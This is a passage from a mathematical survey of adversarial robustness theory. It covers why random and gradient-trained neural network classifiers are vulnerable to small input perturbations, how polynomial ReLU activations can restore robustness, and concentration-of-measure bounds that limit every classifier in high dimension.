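Neither theorem covers the pointwise adversary, because its risk can jump when the data change slightly. Kim and Kwon place three equally weighted classes at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and measure distance by the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. With a budget of 1, the adversary can move all three to the origin, so every classifier has an error of at least $2/3$. If the third class lies any further to the left, it can no longer meet either of the other classes, and the lowest possible error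 drops to $1/3$.

High dimension is a problem for the other adversaries too. For a classifier that is optimal on the sample, Kim and Kwon bound the expected excess of its population risk over $R(P)$ by a term of order $N^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$, or by one that shrinks faster if the data have a lower intrinsic dimension. The lower bound on $R(P)$ can also become vacuous. With the quadratic cost, merging two examples from different classes helps the adversary only if they lie less than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ apart. If no two sample points from different classes are that close, $R(P_N)$ is zero, even if the classes overlap in the population.

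## Neural networks: random weights and weights reached by training

When the classes lie far apart, some classifier is robust, so any guaranteed vulnerability must come from the model and how its weights were set. Untrained networks are the easiest to analyse because their weights are independent random numbers.

Even a linear score with random weights is vulnerable to small perturbations. If an input $x$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the $d$ weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the score $w\cdot x$ has a standard normal distribution and its gradient $w$ has a length close to 1. An adversary can therefore change the sign of the score by moving the input about $|w\cdot x|$, which is below 0.67 in half of all draws and below 1.96 in 95% of them. For $d=3{,}072$ the input has length 55, so these distances are 1.2% and 3.5% of its length. The score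 is small because its random terms mostly cancel, whereas the adversary can change every term in the same direction.

### Three bounds for a random convolutional network

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the same thing happens in convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position of an image. Their network has a fixed number of convolutional layers with smooth activation functions, followed by a linear unit whose sign is the predicted class. All weights are random, with a standard scaling that developers use to start training. Write $H(x)$ for the output at a fixed input $x$ whose entries are at most 1 in size. The proof needs three bounds, each of which holds with high probability:

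1. The output is not large: $|H(x)|\le a$.
2. Its gradient is not small: $\|\nabla H(x)\|\ge C$.
3. The gradient changes little nearby: $\|\nabla H(x')-\nabla H(x)\|\le C/3$ whenever $x'$ lies within $2a/C$ of $x$.

The constants $a$ and $C$ do not grow or shrink with the size of the input. Suppose the output is positive, and move a distance $2a/C$ in the direction opposite to the gradient at $x$. Everywhere along this path the output falls at a rate of at least $C-C/3=2C/3$, so in total it falls by at least

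$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a,$$

and its sign changes. One gradient step of constant length is therefore enough.

The output is small for the same reason as in the linear example. The gradient is the vector of final weights multiplied back through the layers, and a fixed number of random layers cannot shrink it to nothing. The third bound is the hardest to prove. A gradient can change only if the slopes of the activation functions change, and Daniely and Mehalel bound the effect on the gradient by a product of three factors. One factor depends on the gradient's largest entry and vanishes as the number of positions in the input grows, because a random gradient spreads over all of them. The other two factors, which measure how strongly the layers amplify a vector and how much the slopes change, stay bounded. To control the amplification, they use a Fourier decomposition, which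 splits a convolution over the whole image into many small matrices that act separately.

If most of the $N_0$ input values are not close to zero, the input has length of order $\sqrt{N_0}$, so the perturbation is of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ relative to the input. The linear example shows that this order is the best possible. Under the theorem, the step succeeds with probability at least 95%.

### From fully connected to convolutional networks

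Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind, for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) relaxed the width condition to require only that no layer be exponentially wider than another, and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. Montanari and Wu (2023) removed the width condition.

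In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) extended this line of work to convolutional networks with a much shorter proof that uses concentration of measure instead of gradients. Rotating the input before it enters a random first layer does not change the distribution of the network's output, so the proof can fix the network and rotate the input at random. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ have opposite signs, so each sign occurs on half of the rotated inputs. In high dimension, nearly every rotated input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

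For a fully connected first layer with $d$ inputs, Daniely's theorem gives a perturbation of relative length $\tau/\sqrt{d-2}$ with probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. With 3,072 inputs and 95% probability, this is about 20% of the input's length, compared with 3.5% in the linear example, but the theorem allows any number of further layers of any width. Daniely also covers ReLU networks, but only at fixed depth.

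In a convolutional network, the rotation acts on the channels at each position (such as the colour values of a pixel), so $d$ is the number of channels, not pixels. When there are more positions than channels, the perturbation can be larger than the optimal order, and the proof gives no method for finding it. Daniely and Mehalel fix both problems but add new conditions. Their theorem excludes ReLU but allows smooth variants of it, and it requires that the number of channels not grow too much from one layer to the next. The number of channels must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Neither theorem fits image networks well, because a colour photograph has only three channels per pixel and the first layer usually expands these to dozens.

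An untrained network's predictions carry no information, so these theorems show that its output is unstable and not that a correct answer becomes wrong.

### Gradients before training grow with the input

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues considered an adversary who may change every coordinate by a fixed amount. The relevant gradient norm is then the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. They calculated how this norm depends on the input dimension $d$ under He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.

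Consider one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units. The derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over hidden units of products of two weights, with variances $2/d$ and $2/n$. About half of the units are off and contribute nothing. The variance of the derivative is therefore

$$\frac n2\cdot\frac2d\cdot\frac2n=\frac2d.$$

The width $n$ cancels, so each partial derivative has a typical size of $\sqrt{2/d}$. The gradient's Euclidean length is therefore about $\sqrt2$ in any dimension, but the sum of its entries' absolute values grows like $\sqrt d$. For $d=3{,}072$ this sum is about 63, and doubling the height and width of the image doubles it. If the input coordinates have a typical size of 1, the output has a typical size of 1.4. Changing every coordinate by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the output by 1.9 to first order, which is enough to reverse its sign.

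Deeper networks have many more paths from a pixel to the output, but the weights along each path are smaller, which exactly offsets the increase. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore obtain the same growth for almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional ReLU layers, assuming that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$, without accounting for how typical weights shrink as inputs are added. Smaller initial weights would reduce the gradients, but in a deep network they would also make the signal vanish and training impossible. The theorem does not cover residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer.

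Vulnerability still grew with dimension after training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test on about 80,000 larger ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrunk to different sizes, and found much the same dependence on dimension.

### Why training leads to a margin problem

Theorems on random weights do not carry over to trained networks, whose weights depend on the data. For classification without weight decay, the long-run behaviour of training supplies a substitute for randomness. Consider a two-layer ReLU network

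$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

with labels $y_i=\pm1$, margins $q_i=y_if_\theta(x_i)$ and the exponential loss $e^{-q}$, which logistic loss resembles at large margins. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small, and it moves the weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sum_i e^{-q_i}\,\nabla_\theta q_i.$$

Multiplying all weights and biases by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^2$. Once the network classifies every example correctly, larger weights therefore always lower the loss further, and the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predictions. Meanwhile the factors $e^{-q_i}$ concentrate on the examples with the smallest margins, since an example whose margin is larger by 10 counts about 22,000 times less. If the direction settles down, the weights must end up proportional to their own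 rate of change. After rescaling so that the smallest margin is 1, this means

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta q_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ q_i=1.$$

These are the KKT conditions for minimising $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ subject to $q_i\ge1$ for every example. Training therefore eventually behaves as if it penalised large weights, and the equation has the same form as the one weight decay produces. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction converges to such a point if the loss ever becomes small enough for every example to be classified correctly. The point need not even be a local optimum of the margin problem.

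### Small weights against robustness

For a linear classifier with a given margin, smaller weights mean a larger distance to the decision boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir show in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this does not hold for networks with a hidden layer. Their example has $d$ perpendicular inputs of length $\sqrt d$, half in each class. For $d=3{,}072$, the table gives two networks from their example and a third that shares units more widely. All three have a margin of exactly 1 on every input. The middle column allows for the best rescaling between layers.

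| Network | Sum of squared weights | Distance to a changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, bias $-1$ | 6,148 | at least 27.7 |
| One unit per example, no bias | 111 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 2.8 | 1.0 |

In the first network, unit $j$ computes $2x_j\cdot x/d-1$. This equals 1 at the unit's own example and $-1$ at every other example, so only one unit is on, and an adversary must move the input far to switch on another. The bias that creates this buffer requires larger weights. Without the bias, every other unit is exactly at its threshold. A small step towards all 1,536 examples of the opposite class then activates 1,536 units slightly, and their contributions add up. The third network replaces the units of each class with a single unit that points towards the average of that class. It has by far the smallest weights and is the easiest to fool.

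More generally, if no two inputs have an inner product above $(1-\epsilon)d$ in absolute value, for some fixed $\epsilon>0$, a network with one unit per example fits every example and withstands perturbations of length $\epsilon\sqrt d/4$. Vardi and colleagues prove that training still ends at a vulnerable network when the inputs are close enough to perpendicular.

### The proof for nearly perpendicular data

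Let there be $m$ examples of length $\sqrt d$, with at least a share $c$ in each class, and let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between two of them. The theorem requires

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

One vector $z=\eta u$, of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, then reverses the output on all examples at every KKT point. Here $\eta$ is a positive number and $u=\sum_iy_ix_i$ is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones.

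The argument is easiest to follow when every output weight $v_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The KKT conditions then give

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_iy_is_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_iy_is_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is on at example $i$, 0 if it is off, and something in between at the kink. Every weight vector is thus a combination of training inputs, with signs that match the labels.

The first step of the proof is to show that every example has a margin of exactly 1. If example $i$ had a larger margin, $\lambda_i$ would be zero, and the network's output at $x_i$ would come entirely from the small overlaps between $x_i$ and other inputs. Some other example $r$ would then need a coefficient, summed over the units of one sign, above $1/(m(p+1))\ge3/(d+1)$. Example $r$ contributes $d+1$ times this coefficient to the output at $x_r$, and by the condition on $m$, interference from all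 other examples cancels at most two thirds of that contribution. The margin at $x_r$ would therefore exceed 1, so $\lambda_r$ would also be zero, which contradicts its large coefficient.

Now move a positive example from $x_i$ to $x_i-\eta u$. For a unit with $v_j=+1$,

$$w_j\cdot u\ \ge\ (d-mp)\sum_q\lambda_qs_{qj}\ \ge\ 0,$$

because each input has inner product $d$ with itself and at most $p$ in size with any other. The move therefore cannot raise the contribution of any positive unit. By the same calculation, it raises the input to every negative unit by at least $\eta(d-mp)\sum_q\lambda_qs_{qj}$.

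A negative unit that is off does not respond until its input reaches zero. At a positive example, that input is at least $-(p+1)\sum_q\lambda_qs_{qj}$, because only overlaps between different examples can push it down while the unit is off. A first stage with $\eta_1=(p+1)/(d-mp)$ therefore brings the inputs of all negative units to at least zero. After that, any increase in these inputs lowers the output. The negative units' coefficients cannot all be tiny, because the network has to reach an output of $-1$ on the negative examples, so a second stage with $\eta_2$ of order $1/(cm)$ is enough to lower the output from 1 to $-1$. Since $u$ has length of order $\sqrt{md}$, the total move has length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$. The same argument applies to negative examples with the signs exchanged.

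With 1,024 perpendicular inputs of length 55 in 3,072 dimensions and classes of equal size, the constants in the proof give a perturbation of length 8.7. At that budget, the trained network's robust accuracy on its own training set is zero, even though its training loss and the input gradients of that loss tend to zero as the weights grow. The robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7.

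The vector $z$ depends only on the data, not on the network's width. This fits the common observation that a perturbation made for one network often fools others trained on the same data.

The condition on $m$ is strict for data that are only roughly perpendicular. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically satisfy it for only about eight examples, and the perturbation guaranteed by the proof is then longer than the inputs. The theorem becomes informative for such data only in much higher dimensions.

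Experiments suggest that the conclusion holds far beyond the conditions covered by the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs of dimension $d$ from 100 to 1,000, with between $d^{0.5}$ and $d^{1.5}$ examples, until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ reversed the predictions on all of these examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units barely changed the perturbation's size.

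### Clustered data and fresh examples

The theorem applies only to training examples, and its condition holds only when there are fewer of them than input dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by requiring clusters, instead of single examples, to be nearly perpendicular. The data come from $k$ clusters with centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate. All examples in a cluster share a label. A sample of $k\ln^2d$ examples is large enough, essentially because it includes examples from every cluster.

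With high probability over the sample, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions then classifies almost all fresh examples correctly. Yet a single vector proportional to $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ reverses its predictions on almost all of them. The vector's length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, where $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. The vector that reverses predictions depends only on the cluster centres, so an adversary who knows the population can compute it without the training sample or the network.

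If the clusters are tight, with $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, a much simpler classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is as accurate as the network, but fooling it takes a much larger perturbation, of order $\sqrt d$.

These assumptions also need high dimension. Frei and colleagues require

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

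With perpendicular centres in 3,072 dimensions, this allows at most nine clusters when $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$ and fewer than two when $\sigma=1$. Two clusters with $\sigma=1$ require about 1.4 million dimensions.

The KKT conditions describe the limit of training, which training may approach very slowly, with an error that shrinks only like $1/\log t$. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses gradient descent over a finite time, for perpendicular clusters, small initial weights and fixed output weights. It proves that the weights of each hidden unit converge to an average of cluster centres in which each centre counts nearly equally. The trained network therefore resembles the network in the table with a single unit per class, and it withstands only perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

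Li and colleagues also found a remedy that keeps the ReLU units. If the training labels identify each example's cluster, and the network learns to tell all $k$ clusters apart, one can combine its outputs into a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The network can average cluster centres only when the training labels group several clusters together.

### A different activation function

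Another remedy leaves the labels alone. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, in which a hidden unit outputs

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

Setting the exponent $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. This $p$ is unrelated to inner products or Wasserstein orders. For an input of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$ below 90 degrees to $w$, the output is $\|w\|\cos^p\varphi$, so a larger $p$ makes the unit respond more selectively to inputs close to the direction of $w$.

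In the margin problem, suppose a class has $K_1$ perpendicular cluster centres of length 1. A single unit pointing at their average has $\cos\varphi=1/\sqrt{K_1}$ for each centre. To give every centre a score of 1, the sum of its squared weights, including the output weight, must be at least $2K_1^{p/2}$. Using a separate unit for each centre requires a total of $2K_1$. With six clusters, the shared unit requires 4.9 for the ordinary ReLU ($p=1$) and 29.4 for $p=3$, while separate units require 12 in both cases. The shared unit has the smaller total when $p<2$, separate units have the smaller total when $p>2$, and the totals are equal at $p=2$.

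Min and Vidal reach the same dividing line by studying the early phase of training from small initial weights. In this phase, a unit turns towards a weighted sum of its class's centres, where each centre's coefficient is proportional to $\cos^{p-1}\varphi$ and $\varphi$ is the angle between the unit and that centre. Suppose a unit lies between two perpendicular centres, 40 degrees from one and 50 from the other. For $p=1$ the coefficients are equal, so the unit turns towards the average of the centres, at 45 degrees. For $p=2$ the sum points along the unit itself, so the unit does not turn. For $p=3$ the sum points 35 degrees from the nearer centre, so the unit turns towards that centre and continues until it reaches it.

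Separate units with a high exponent are robust without a bias. Moving an input by 0.1 towards the centre of another cluster raises the output of that cluster's unit by 0.1 with the ordinary ReLU, but by only 0.001 when the ReLU is raised to the power $p=3$. With $K$ clusters and centres of length 1, a perturbation of size about $1/\sqrt K$ is enough to fool the averaging classifier. The classifier with separate units withstands perturbations of size up to almost $\sqrt2/2$, which is half the distance between two centres and the limit for any classifier.

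In 2024, the claim that training finds these two classifiers was still a conjecture. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half, and Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half for every $p>2$. When the clusters are tight and the dimension is high, gradient flow on training data without adversarial examples reaches a network that withstands perturbations of size arbitrarily close to $\sqrt2/2$.

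The proofs of vulnerability depend on the ordinary ReLU activation, which lets many weak responses add up in proportion to the size of a perturbation. The output of a polynomial ReLU network also scales like $\alpha^2$ when all its weights grow by a factor $\alpha$, so the results on convergence to KKT points apply to it as well. Gradient flow and small weights therefore do not force vulnerability on their own.

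Besides a particular activation, the robustness theorem requires squared loss and equal numbers of examples per cluster, and it covers only a limited period of training. The initial weights must be small, and each unit must start clearly closer to one centre than to any other. Random initial weights violate this last condition, because the gap is typically of order $1/\sqrt D$ in $D$ dimensions and the theorem requires a constant gap. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still reached the robust classifier.

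Melamed and colleagues (2024) found that large initial weights can make a trained network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient steps change the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the components of the weights perpendicular to all the data keep their random starting values. An adversary can exploit these components as in an untrained network.

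The benefit persists on real data, but the explanation is less certain. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, so that each digit forms a natural cluster within its class. Higher exponents gave better robust accuracy and slightly better ordinary accuracy, although the hidden units did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal found the same improvement when classifying Caltech256 photographs into ten artificial groups, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

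### Deeper networks and other training methods

Vardi and colleagues left deeper ReLU networks as an open question. Later work has extended the first half of the argument, convergence to KKT points. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves this convergence for gradient descent with exponential loss on deep networks whose output scales only approximately as a power of their weights, including networks with residual connections. The proof assumes that the network separates the training classes strongly enough at some point in training.

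The second half of the proof, which goes from the KKT conditions to a perturbation, is harder to extend to deeper networks. In a two-layer network, the sign of $v_j$ determines whether unit $j$ raises or lowers the output, whatever the input. In a deeper network, a first-layer unit can raise the output at one example and lower it at another, depending on which later units are on. Its weights are still a combination of training inputs, but the signs of the coefficients need not match the labels. The product $w_j\cdot u$, on which the proof relies, can then be positive or negative for any unit.

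The KKT conditions depend on the training method. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two widely used alternatives to plain gradient descent and states the margin problem for a general norm of the weights. When the norm is not Euclidean, the KKT conditions no longer make the weights a sum of example gradients, so the formula for $w_j$ fails even with two layers.

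The evidence on depth is experimental. Min and Vidal trained several networks on 20 Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, with 12 clusters in one class and 8 in the other. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network and one with tanh units all failed to reach the maximum robustness that the data allow. A two-layer polynomial ReLU network with $p=3$ came close to that maximum.

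## High-dimensional data that leave every classifier vulnerable

A different activation function or finer training labels can remove the vulnerability that gradient descent causes in two-layer networks. Neither helps if the data leave every classifier vulnerable. Several theorems show that this happens in high dimension if either the measure of the data concentrates and the classifier makes some errors, or no class is packed too densely into a small region.

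### How small regions get large neighbourhoods

On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a random point's coordinate along any given axis is typically about 0.018 in size. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever axis defines it, and extending a hemisphere slightly past its edge covers almost the whole surface.

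Write $E_\delta$ for the set of all points within distance $\delta$ of a set $E$. Among sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest such neighbourhood. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* uses this classical fact to show that if $E$ covers at least half the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, the share of the sphere outside $E_\delta$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\delta^2/2}.$$

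For $n=3{,}072$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 1.3%. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a hemisphere enlarged by 0.05 still leaves 47.5% uncovered.

For the standard normal distribution $\gamma$ and Euclidean distance, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

$$\gamma(E_\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\gamma(E))+\delta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a single normal variable. Equality holds when $E$ is a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The distance of 4.7 mentioned earlier, within which any region grows from 1% to at least 99%, is the gap between those two quantiles. The dimension does not appear in the formula. It matters only because inputs get longer as $n$ rises, which makes the same distance relatively smaller.

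### Dohmatob's theorem

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends this argument beyond normal distributions. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs from one class, and suppose that it satisfies the order-2 transport inequality that Gao assumed, known as Talagrand's inequality. With $\tau=2\sigma^2$, it reads

$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}\qquad\text{for every distribution }\nu.$$

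The constant $\sigma$ acts as the noise level of the class. For a normal distribution it is the largest standard deviation in any direction.

Let $B$ be the set of inputs to which the classifier gives some other label, so that $\beta=\mu(B)$ is its error rate on the class. Let $A$ be the set of inputs more than $\delta$ away from $B$. A pointwise adversary with budget $\delta$ cannot push these inputs into $B$, so $a=\mu(A)$ is the robust accuracy on the class.

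Now restrict $\mu$ to $B$ and rescale it to total probability 1. The resulting distribution $\mu_B$ has density $1/\beta$ relative to $\mu$ on $B$ and zero elsewhere, so $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_B\|\mu)=\ln(1/\beta)$. In the same way, restricting $\mu$ to $A$ gives a distribution $\mu_A$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_A\|\mu)=\ln(1/a)$. Every point of $A$ lies more than $\delta$ from every point of $B$, so any plan that transports $\mu_B$ to $\mu_A$ has to move all the mass at least that far. The triangle inequality and Talagrand's inequality then give

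$$\delta\ \le\ W_2(\mu_B,\mu_A)\ \le\ W_2(\mu_B,\mu)+W_2(\mu,\mu_A)\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\beta}+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1a}.$$

Solving for $a$ yields the theorem. With $\delta_0=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}$, every classifier satisfies

$$a\ \le\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\delta-\delta_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\qquad\text{for }\delta\ge\delta_0.$$

With a noise level of 1, a clean error of 1% and a budget of 5, $\delta_0=\sqrt{2\ln100}\approx3.03$ and robust accuracy is at most $e^{-1.97^2/2}$, or 14.5%. For a normal distribution, the isoperimetric inequality lowers this limit to 0.4%. A standard normal input in 3,072 dimensions has a typical length of 55, so the budget is about 9% of that length.

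Integrating the bound over all perturbation budgets shows that the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most $\delta_0+\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, which is 4.3 in the example. The limit on robust accuracy also applies to the stronger Wasserstein adversaries of finite order.

Greater accuracy raises $\delta_0$ only slowly. Cutting the error from 1% to one in a million increases it from 3.03 to 5.26. With no errors, $\delta_0$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

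Whether such a limit should cause concern depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose two standard normal classes are equally common and the best possible classifier has a 1% error. Their centres are then 4.65 apart, so a perturbation within a budget of 5 can move an input from one centre past the other, where the new label may well be right. If the centres are 20 apart, the best classifier's error is about $10^{-23}$, and $\delta_0$ is 10.3, slightly more than the distance from a centre to the midpoint. A classifier with a 1% error on these data is still vulnerable at a budget of 5, but a better classifier could avoid both the errors and the vulnerability.

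Dohmatob also states a version for an adversary who may change every coordinate, with a critical budget per coordinate that is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$, but this version is false. The proof assumes that the Euclidean distance between two points is spread evenly across the coordinates, but the points may differ in only one. Consider a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate of a standard normal input is below $-2.33$. Changing each of the 3,072 coordinates by 0.09, which moves the input a Euclidean distance of 5, raises the error from 1% to 1.3%, whereas the false version predicts at least 85%.

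*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that when the data are standard normal, error regions of this shape are the hardest for such an adversary to reach. The guarantee for a budget of 5 per coordinate is therefore no stronger than the one for a Euclidean budget of 5.

### Three theorems and two definitions of failure

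Dohmatob's theorem needs an error to start from. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* removes this requirement by limiting how densely a class may be packed. Suppose that inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^n$, that the density of a class never exceeds $U$ times the uniform density, and that the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class. The other labels then fill at least half the cube, and their neighbourhood covers nearly all of it. The remaining volume can hold at most $U$ times its own size in probability, so a random input from the class is wrongly labelled, or lies within $\delta$ of a wrong label, with probability at least

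$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\delta^2}}{2\pi\delta}.$$

(The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.)

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) allows any concentrated distribution but counts a moved input as an error only if the prediction is wrong at its new location. Its concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of the data that can lie more than $b$ away from a set holding at least half the data. If a classifier's error exceeds $\alpha(b_1)$, an attacker who can move each input by up to $b_1$ can raise the error to more than one half. Otherwise, at least half the data would lie more than $b_1$ from every error, so by the definition of $\alpha$ the classifier's error could be at most $\alpha(b_1)$, a contradiction. If the attacker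 can move each input a further $b_2$, the error rises to at least $1-\alpha(b_2)$.

This generality also covers adversaries who change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. If the coordinates are independent, whatever their individual distributions, an inequality of Talagrand's implies that changing 169 of 3,072 coordinates is enough to raise the error from 1% to 99%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the result does not apply directly to images.

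| Theorem | The new prediction must differ from | Condition on the data | Classifier without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob | the original input's class | Talagrand's inequality within the class | no limit |
| *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* | the original input's class | bounded density on a sphere or cube | vulnerable |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | the true class at the new location | concentration of the whole input distribution | robust by definition |

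The definitions agree when small perturbations never change the true class.

### Data packed into small regions

The density condition is fragile in high dimension. At a budget of 5, the cube theorem multiplies $U$ by about $2.4\times10^{-36}$, so the guarantee holds even for very large $U$. But a class spread evenly over a smaller cube of side 0.97 has $U=0.97^{-3072}\approx4\times10^{40}$, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous. Such a class may still be vulnerable, but the theorem does not prove it.

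Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that some packing is necessary for robustness. They call such data concentrated. "Localised", the term used in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Let inputs lie in the unit ball $\mathbb B$ in $n$ dimensions, let $R$ be the region that a classifier assigns to one class, and let $S$ be the part of $R$ at least $\delta$ away from any other label. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of a sum of two sets from below, gives

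$$\mathrm{vol}(S)^{1/n}+\delta\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathbb B)^{1/n}\ \le\ \mathrm{vol}(R)^{1/n}.$$

Since $R$ fits inside the ball, $\mathrm{vol}(S)\le(1-\delta)^n\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\le e^{-n\delta}\,\mathrm{vol}(R)$. If a classifier is robust on most inputs of a class, most of that class must therefore fit into an exponentially small part of its region. For $n=3{,}072$ and a budget of 1% of the ball's radius, that part is less than $5\times10^{-14}$ of the region. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because shrinking any shape by 1% in every direction reduces its volume by about the same factor.

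Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Suppose each class $k$ has at least $1-\eta$ of its probability in a set $S_k$ and at most $\rho$ of it within $2\delta$ of the other classes' sets. A classifier that extends each label to distance $\delta$ around its set, with overlaps removed, then has an error under attack of at most $\eta+\rho$. The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for learning one.

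Their example on the unit sphere shows how robust a classifier can be when one class is localised. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point $P$, with all distances from $P$ up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The first class has unbounded density at $P$, so the sphere theorem gives no limit for it. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies about 1.57 from $P$. A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.8 from $P$ therefore withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.7 on the whole first class and on more than 99.9% of the second.

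Localised data can still satisfy Talagrand's inequality. A standard normal distribution on a 20-dimensional subspace of the 3,072 dimensions occupies no volume, yet it satisfies the inequality with $\sigma=1$, so Dohmatob's limit of 14.5% still holds for a 1% error and a budget of 5. But the inputs have a typical length of only 4.5, compared with 55 when the distribution spans all 3,072 dimensions, so the budget is larger than a typical input.

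*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* describes a case in which dimension has no effect on the best achievable robustness. The paper enlarges MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. If every classifier of the small images is vulnerable at a Euclidean budget $\delta$, every classifier of the large ones is equally vulnerable at $b\delta$, and the reverse also holds. The Euclidean norm of each image also grows by a factor of $b$, so the budget relative to that norm is unchanged.

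Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became far more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the perturbation size needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. With and without adversarial training, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable than networks trained on digits enlarged to almost the same dimension. The paper attributes this at least partly to the data, since neighbouring pixels are less correlated in CIFAR-10 and its classes are more spread out.

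### Measuring concentration from samples

Dohmatob looked for signs of concentration in MNIST by attacking a convolutional network that was 98% accurate. Its robust accuracy fell slowly as the perturbation budget grew and then dropped sharply, as the bound suggests. But the same drop occurs for any classifier whose inputs lie at similar distances from its decision boundary. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, notes that MNIST may not satisfy Talagrand's inequality.

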